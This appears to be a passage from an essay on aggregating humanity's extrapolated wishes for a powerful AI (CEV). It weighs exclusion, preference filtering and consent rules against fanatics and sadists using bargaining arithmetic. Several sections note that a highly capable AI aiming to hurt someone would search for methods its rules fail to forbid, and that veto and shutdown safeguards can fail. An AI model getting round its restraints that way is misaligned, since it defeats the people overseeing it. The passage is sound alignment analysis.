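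A comment on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* contrasts fanatics with "pure conquerors", who want power but have no reason to want anyone to suffer forever. According to the comment, conquerors should be open to reflection and compromise, at least in principle. Indifferent and malicious heirs differ in much the same way, which suggests that reflection may be least effective on fanatics and malicious heirs, the people who most need it.

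History can't settle the matter, however, because past atrocities don't show what fanatics would want if they had better beliefs. The followers of Hitler and Mao acted on propaganda, fear and false beliefs, which idealisation would remove. People do leave fanatical movements, sometimes as soon as they learn what their leaders have done.

Much also depends on what "reflection" means. Under CEV, a person's own ideals count, which helps with Fred because he wishes to hate less. But a fanatic might feel pity when he sees a heretic in pain, consider it a shameful weakness, and wish to be harder. A procedure that follows his own standards would remove the pity and keep the hatred. More knowledge won't necessarily improve a sadist either, since he could use a better understanding of pain to cause more of it. *What is malevolence?* mentions malignant narcissism, a condition defined partly by sadism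 that the person accepts as part of himself.

If we defined reflection so that nobody ends up wanting others to suffer, for example by requiring that people become kinder as they reflect, the claim that no considered wish is fanatical would be true only by definition. We still wouldn't know what a fanatic would decide if he were free to follow his own reasons.

### Why no experiment reaches idealised wishes

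A researcher could give people who want revenge accurate information and plenty of time to think, then ask them a year later whether they still want it. If most had changed their minds, that would be worth knowing. But the study would not reveal their idealised wishes, which are the wishes they would have under conditions that nobody has ever been in. Their second answers would still be based on limited facts and only one more year of thought.

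It would also be hard to tell reflection from persuasion. Suppose the researcher has a fanatic spend six months with a group of heretics, and the fanatic comes to like them. He may have learned something true about them, or he may just have adopted his new friends' opinions, as he once adopted those of his old friends. To decide which happened, we need a view about which influences count as improvements, and the experiment can't supply one. Two reasonable courses of reflection might lead the same man to different conclusions, depending on which arguments he met first.

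Experiments could still make some answers more likely than others. If hatred nearly always faded as people learned more about those they hated, it would be reasonable to expect it to keep fading. *What is malevolence?* calls for more behavioural studies and for interviews about what attracts people to hurting others. Such interviews could at least show who is ashamed of wanting to hurt others and who is proud of it.

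How much reflection has to achieve depends on how common malice is now. Suppose that three per cent of people are malicious, which is a guess, and that reflection changes nine in ten of them. That leaves 0.3 per cent, and if each of them spends their portion on harm, the total falls below zero only when the harm ratio is above about 330. If reflection changes 999 in a thousand, 0.003 per cent remain malicious, and the ratio would have to be above 33,000.

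Very small shares of the population are also hard to rule out. When a survey of *n* randomly chosen people finds no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, by the usual 95 per cent standard. If researchers had a perfect test for idealised malice, gave it to 11,497 randomly chosen people, the number in the whole review of psychopathy, and found no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.026 per cent. In a world of eight billion, that is roughly two million people, any one of whom could block an agreement under a rule of unanimity.

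## Excluding the agent, filtering his wishes, or protecting the others

If some people, even after long reflection, would still want others to suffer, a group that includes them needs another way to deal with them. It can exclude them from the decision, include them but ignore their cruel wishes, or give the possible victims a say over wishes about them.

### Why the proposal included everyone

Yudkowsky wanted coherent extrapolated volition to include everybody, partly out of fairness, even though excluding malicious heirs seems to sacrifice little when they are only one in a hundred. On Arbital, the question is what someone building a very powerful AI could do that would be least like being "a jerk". A programmer who gave everyone a volcano lair because he liked them wouldn't be selfish, but he would be a jerk to anyone who didn't want one. If he consulted only his friends, he would be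 a jerk to everyone else.

Including everyone may also make agreement easier. Arbital describes two scientists whose estimates of the electron's mass differ by a factor of a million. Neither wants an AI programmed with the other's figure or with one in between, but both could accept an AI that works out the mass from the evidence. Similarly, people who disagree about the future might agree to follow everyone's considered wishes, as long as nobody knows the result yet. If Alice wants the AI to follow only her wishes, she has to convince Carol that they are closer to Carol's than Bob's are. If Carol can't tell whose are closer, the obvious choice is to include all three.

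This argument is weaker if people know who is malicious. Carol may not know whether Alice or Bob is closer to her, but she can be fairly sure that a man who wants her tortured is not.

It is also hard to say where exclusion should stop. Arbital gives two reasons for leaving animals out. First, the programmers might be wrong that animals matter, and if they are right, humanity's considered wishes can correct the omission later. Second, animals' extrapolated wishes might be horrible. Arbital admits that both reasons would equally justify leaving out everyone except the programmers. The remaining difference is practical, since living people can object, withdraw their support or fight for control, and animals can't. Young children and uncontacted tribes can't do much either, but Arbital includes them because ignoring powerless living people seems particularly unfair, their relatives might take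 offence, and "everyone alive" is a simple boundary.

If the aim is to avoid a fight, though, a fanatic with an army has a better claim to be included than a lone sadist. A comment under the entry makes a related objection to equal weights. Some people will want one vote for each living person. Others will want to include every creature whose wishes can be extrapolated, everyone who has ever lived, or future generations, and the rich may want weights that match present influence. The commenter doubts that any of these is an obvious point of agreement. Giving each person enough influence that he has no reason to break away might be a more natural way to prevent conflict. Equal votes would take influence from almost every researcher, investor and regulator.

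The objection concerns how much influence each person should have, so it isn't an argument for excluding anyone. But it does affect *s*. If malicious people were three times as common among the powerful as in the whole population, weighting by present influence would roughly triple their share.

### What exclusion costs

Suppose that excluding the malicious heir would give the others the whole estate, but with a probability *p* that he and his friends start a fight that destroys it. The others can then expect 1 − *p*. If they let him spend his own portion on harm, they get 1 − *s*(1 + *h*). Exclusion is therefore better only if

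*p* < *s*(1 + *h*)

If *s* is one per cent and *h* is 10, they should accept a risk of up to 11 per cent. If the heir is indifferent and wastes his million, the limit is one per cent. Under a majority vote that the malicious heir always loses, they already get everything, so they should accept no risk.

One reply is that fanatics are so unpopular that hardly anybody would fight for them. This is probably true of a man who openly wants to torture his neighbours. It is less clear once somebody has to define "fanatic", because members of many religions and political movements would have reason to fear the definition.

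The group would also make mistakes about whom to exclude. Suppose a test detects 95 per cent of malicious people and misidentifies five per cent of the others as malicious. In a population of 10,000, of whom 100 are malicious, the group would exclude 95 malicious people and 495 innocent ones, so about five in six of those excluded would be innocent.

The five malicious people who passed the test would make up about 0.05 per cent of the remaining voters. In the two-party Nash bargain from a random-dictator baseline, with *h* at 100, malicious people would get about 2.7 per cent of the resources, down from 51 per cent but still 51 times their share of the voters. Exclusion reduces *s* without changing the rule that multiplies it, and under unanimity a single malicious person who passed the test could still block everything.

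### Excluding people only if the result is horrible

Yudkowsky considered a kind of exclusion for a different case, the "selfish bastards" problem, in which 90 per cent of humanity want to own artificial people as slaves. The people building the AI are in the other ten per cent and can't outbid the majority.

Most of the reasons for including everyone then fail. Fairness to the 90 per cent has to be set against fairness to the artificial people. The builders wouldn't be betraying supporters, since by assumption the 90 per cent neither supported the project nor were in a position to stop it. Nor could the builders say that they were deferring to better judgment than their own. Arbital proposes a staged procedure:

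1. Work out what everyone on Earth would want.
2. Work out what the project's contributors would want, giving more weight to those who contributed more, and let them accept or reject the first result without amending it.
3. If they reject it, start again with everyone, but discard the parts of people's thinking that, given unchecked power, would neither consult others' wishes nor care about their welfare.
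4. Let the contributors accept or reject this fallback. If they reject it too, the AI shuts down safely and people think again.

Two further rules prevent strategic behaviour. The extrapolated people in the first stage must not take the coming vote into account. The contributors must judge whether the first result is too horrible to allow, and must not reject it just because they would prefer the fallback.

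The fallback is used only in an emergency, and it discards parts of people, not necessarily whole people. Someone might still demand that the group include the part of him that would ignore everyone else. Arbital answers that if he thinks it is all right to act unilaterally, he can't object when others unilaterally remove that part, and it calls this "poetic justice".

This is a good answer to the man himself, but it doesn't show that removing him is right. A burglar who sees nothing wrong with theft can't consistently complain when somebody robs him, yet robbing him is still wrong. His sister, who respects other people's property, can object on his behalf, and so can anyone who believes people have equal standing whatever they would do with power.

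The test is also so demanding that the fallback could discard a large part of humanity. Hardly anyone has had unchecked power, and many people who behave decently among equals might stop consulting others if they had it. Yet the test could miss a sincere retributivist who would consult everyone, care about the heretics in his own way, and still vote to punish them. He has never claimed a right to act unilaterally, so the argument from poetic justice doesn't apply to him.

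Arbital has a stronger defence of the final shutdown. If the builders would regret having made the AI, fairness doesn't oblige them to let others use that work against them. This argument doesn't depend on what the other people believe, and it fits the view that nobody has to help with a serious wrong. But it only justifies refusing to run the AI, not running a different one that governs people whose wishes it leaves out.

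The fanatics' "lesser punishment" is certainly horrible, so the contributors' vote would probably stop it, provided the contributors reach their verdict by a safe rule. If they bargain from a random-dictator baseline and one of them is a fanatic, he has the same leverage over the vote as the other fanatics have in the full parliament. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg discusses a similar safeguard, a "last judge" who can veto the outcome after extrapolation. He points out that it might fail, either because someone builds it badly or because the definition of extrapolation is wrong. Having such a safeguard therefore doesn't justify choosing a dangerous goal.

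### Ignoring malicious wishes

The economist John Harsanyi, in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior* (1977), proposed keeping a malicious person in the moral community but ignoring his hostile preferences. Harsanyi was a utilitarian who wanted society to satisfy people's preferences as far as possible, but he excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that we care about other people's preferences out of goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another.

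In the estate example, filtering removes the multiplier that exclusion leaves in place. If the bargain ignores the malicious heir's wish for harm, the others no longer have to fear what he would do if he won the draw. The effective harm ratio is zero, and his portion falls from 51 per cent to one per cent, which he can spend on a house like anyone else. Filtering also works against a majority of 51 who have a faint wish to hurt the other 49, since it ignores a malicious wish however many people share it.

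But the filter applies only to the group's decision. If the malicious heir takes his million and spends it on cruelty, the total is still 0.89 with *h* at 10. The group would also need a rule about what people may do with their portions.

The political philosopher Robert Goodin compared these two kinds of restriction in his essay *Laundering Preferences* (1986). Rights restrict which outcomes a group may choose, while laundering excludes some preferences from the decision. The difference matters when rights are incomplete. Suppose the gardener has a right not to be beaten, but no right to his present wages. If the group still counts the malicious heir's wish to hurt him, that wish will weigh in favour of cutting the gardener's pay instead. If the group excludes the wish, it can't affect the decision about wages either.

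Ronald Dworkin drew a wider distinction in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) between personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of something, and external preferences, which are about what other people should have. Dworkin thought that counting external preferences gives some people more than an equal say. If a town is choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre, and many non-swimmers want the pool because they admire athletes, the swimmers' wishes in effect count more than once. Hostile preferences make their targets' wishes count for less.

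Ignoring all external preferences would exclude the sadist's wishes, but also kind ones. The heirs who would pay to keep the tannery off the river have a wish about the villagers, so it is external, and if it were ignored, the village's interests wouldn't count in the decision. The same is true of people's wishes to protect animals. Dworkin thought that democracies couldn't separate external preferences from personal ones in practice, so he did not propose to sort through everyone's votes. He thought that rights should instead protect people from decisions likely to rest on contempt for them.

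The main objection to filtering is that it gives up neutrality. Much of the appeal of following everyone's wishes is that people who disagree about morality can accept it without first settling their disagreement. If some wishes are to be ignored, those people will argue about which ones. Envy, for example, can be hard to tell apart from an objection to unfairness. Of the players who burned other players' undeserved gifts in Zizzo and Oswald's experiment, some may have been envious and some may have objected to the unfairness.

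Harsanyi can reply that anyone who counts preferences must have a reason for counting them, and that his own reason doesn't apply to malicious ones. This reply is convincing if the group includes everyone out of goodwill, but less convincing if it does so to avoid a fight, because a fanatic may fight just as hard when others ignore his most important wish as when they exclude him.

A sincere retributivist is the hardest case for a filter. If the filter excludes only wishes that come from motives such as sadism and hatred, his wish to see heretics punished still counts, and he has the same bargaining advantage as before. The group could instead ignore every wish that somebody should suffer, whatever the motive. It would then also ignore the common belief that murderers deserve prison, although it could still imprison them to protect other people.

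Even this might not be enough, because the retributivist may not mention suffering. He may want heretics to live in silence in a cold valley because he thinks they belong there, or he may want the AI to obey a scripture that happens to require them to live that way. The designers would have to anticipate every such wish.

### Giving people a say over wishes about them

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg proposes that the AI take a wish about a person, Steve, into account only if the wish expresses concern for Steve's wellbeing or Steve approves of counting it. The same rule protects everyone else, and it doesn't require a list of bad motives.

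In the bargain with the fanatics, the heretics would not approve of counting a wish for their own torture, so under Cederborg's rule no delegate could vote for that torture. The heretics would then have nothing to fear from the imaginary lottery and no reason to accept a lesser punishment. Unlike Harsanyi's filter, the rule treats the sadist and the sincere retributivist alike. Changing the disagreement point could also remove the fanatics' advantage, but Cederborg's rule removes it even if the delegates still believe in the lottery.

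A fanatic might say that he is concerned for the heretics, because torment will save their souls. Cederborg expects any ordinary reading of his rule to exclude this. It probably would exclude torture, but milder cases are harder to judge.

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes a man named Dave who likes cracking his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Everyone else wants him to stop liking it. They all care equally strongly, they agree about everything else, and none of them values individual autonomy or obedience to the group for its own sake. An AI could change Dave without side effects. Cederborg argues that an AI that does what the group wants must change him, while an AI that gives Dave meaningful influence over wishes about himself must leave him alone. He concludes that no AI can do both, and therefore that CEV of humanity can't give people this influence.

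If the others had valued Dave's independence, a group-following AI would have left him alone, but only because they happened to want that. Cederborg compares this to a world where everyone cares only about cheesecake. An AI designed to make cheesecake would then do the same thing as an AI designed to follow people's wishes, even though the designs differ.

The conclusion depends partly on what counts as a group decision. A country whose constitution protects minorities still makes decisions as a group, and one might say the same of an AI that follows humanity's wishes within similar limits. But Cederborg is right that CEV, as Yudkowsky described it, contains no such limit, so Dave has roughly one vote in eight billion on the AI's goals for him.

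Dave's case also shows a gap in the earlier rule. Suppose the others want to change him because they think the habit is bad for his joints. Their wish expresses concern for his wellbeing, so it seems to count without his approval, and they outvote him again. If the group required approval even for kind wishes, it would need some other way to count a wish that an unconscious man should recover.

### Why this influence may be necessary but not enough

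Cederborg thinks people need influence over wishes about themselves to be safe, because an AI much cleverer than its designers could get around the rules that restrain it. Once such an AI aims to hurt Steve, it can look for a method that nobody thought to forbid, or attack whatever he cares about. So the best time to protect him is when the AI acquires its aims.

An AI that serves a group by following its members' wishes, as combined by some rule, can be very bad for a particular member. Cederborg compares expecting such an AI to be good for every member to expecting that whatever a person wants must be good for his cells. If Gregg wants to upload his mind to a computer and leave his body behind, an AI that helps him will let all his cells die. This can happen without the AI misunderstanding Gregg, because his interests are different from those of his cells.

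Cederborg goes further and says that someone without this influence has no reason to expect the AI to help him instead of hurting him. That seems too strong. Steve knows something about other people, and if 99 per cent of them wish him well and the group decides by majority vote, he can reasonably expect a good result. He may need the influence to guarantee a good outcome, but he could get one without it. But the parliament also looked safe for years, so Steve should not be too confident that he has understood the rule.

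Cederborg also stresses that this influence is far from sufficient. For example, the indifferent heir wants a tannery, not sick villagers, so his wish isn't about them in the relevant sense. The villagers could refuse approval for every hostile wish and still drink water polluted by the tannery.

It can also be hard to decide whom a wish is about. A woman who wants her violent former husband kept away has a wish about him. He doesn't approve of it, and it isn't for his benefit, so it seems the AI would have to ignore it. She can restate it as a wish for her own safety, which seems fair. But a fanatic can also say he has no wishes about heretics and only wants to live in a world that obeys God's law.

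### People who do not exist yet

The rule protects the people whose wishes the AI consults. It helps when fanatics want the AI to create minds and torture them in order to hurt a heretic, because that wish is about the heretic and he can refuse to let it count. But it doesn't help when a sadist wants to create a stranger and hurt her, without caring how anyone else feels about it, because she doesn't exist yet and so can't refuse.

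The group could extend the rule to anyone who might come to exist. Since those people can't approve in advance, a wish about them would count only if it expressed concern for their wellbeing. This would stop the sadist, but it might also stop couples who want a child for company or to take over the farm, even if the child would have a good life.

Asking the new person afterwards doesn't solve the problem either, because a powerful AI could design someone who approves of her own mistreatment. Giving every new person an equal share of the influence would also be unsafe, because a malicious man could then create a million people who agree with him.

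Fixed rights do better here. A rule that nobody may create a person to be tortured doesn't need the victim's approval, and it can protect her from side effects as well as from malice. A right to clean water could also protect the villagers.

A fixed list of rights has the disadvantage that somebody must write it in advance. Arbital gives the hypothetical example of ancient Greeks who build a powerful AI and program it to value glorious deaths in battle. If they had given it a list of rights instead, the list would probably have omitted some that we consider essential. Under Cederborg's rule, each person decides what to accept and can change his mind. A boxer may accept his opponent's wish to hit him, while someone else may refuse to be hit.

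Cederborg's point about clever AIs also counts against relying on rights alone. An AI that still wants to hurt people will search for ways to do it that the list of rights doesn't rule out, so gaps in the list are much more dangerous than they would be if it had no such wish. The two protections therefore work best together. Cederborg's rule limits what the AI aims at, and rights cover side effects and people who can't yet speak for themselves.

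### Five people, a cake and a sadist

The comment that suggested the case of five people, cake and spanking gave no numbers, so suppose there are 20 slices of cake and the sadist is one of the five, which makes *s* 20 per cent. A spanking is as bad for the victim as losing ten slices, and as good for the sadist as eating five. If one of the other four wins the draw, the four share the cake and leave him none. If he wins, he eats it all and spanks the other four.

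The draw is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 40, or eight slices, to the other four together, and 0.2 × (20 + 20), also eight, to the sadist. If they agree on a deal without spanking, they have 20 slices to divide, and the two-party Nash bargain gives each side ten. If all five bargain separately, the sadist gets 8.8. If he had wanted only cake, he would have got four, a one-fifth share.

| How the group treats the sadist | His slices | Slices for each of the others |
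|---|---|---|
| Bargains with him from a random-dictator baseline | 10 | 2.5 |
| Excludes him | 0 | 5 |
| Ignores malice | 4 | 4 |
| Ignores malice, but he sincerely believes that one person deserves a spanking | 5.5 | about 3.6 |
| Lets each person decide which hostile wishes about them count | 4 | 4 |

Excluding the agent gives the others the most cake, five slices each, if he leaves quietly. Sharing fairly with him would give them four each, so exclusion is worth the risk only if the chance that he knocks the cake onto the floor is below 20 per cent. Exclusion also takes away his say over the cake, although there was nothing wrong with his wanting some.

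The staged procedure might change nothing. If the two people who baked the cake checked the original deal, they would find that everyone got some cake and nobody got a spanking. The deal is unfair, but hardly too horrible to allow. If they rejected it anyway, the fallback would exclude anyone who wouldn't care about the others if he controlled the cake. On a strict reading, it would also exclude the four who planned to leave the sadist with nothing.

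Harsanyi's filter gives everyone four slices when the fifth person is a sadist. But suppose he is a retributivist who sincerely believes that Ben deserves a spanking for stealing a slice last week. A filter based only on motives counts the retributivist's wish, and his portion rises to 5.5 slices. Under Cederborg's rule, Ben can refuse to let the wish count, and everyone gets four again.

Cederborg's rule also leaves room for consent. If Clara dislikes a spanking only as much as losing two slices, the sadist can offer her three of his four slices in exchange for spanking her, and both will be better off. But suppose he could use his four slices to create a sixth person and spank her instead. She would not be one of the people dividing the cake, and she could not object beforehand because she would not yet exist. She would be safe only if the others had agreed, before cutting the cake, that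 nobody may do this.
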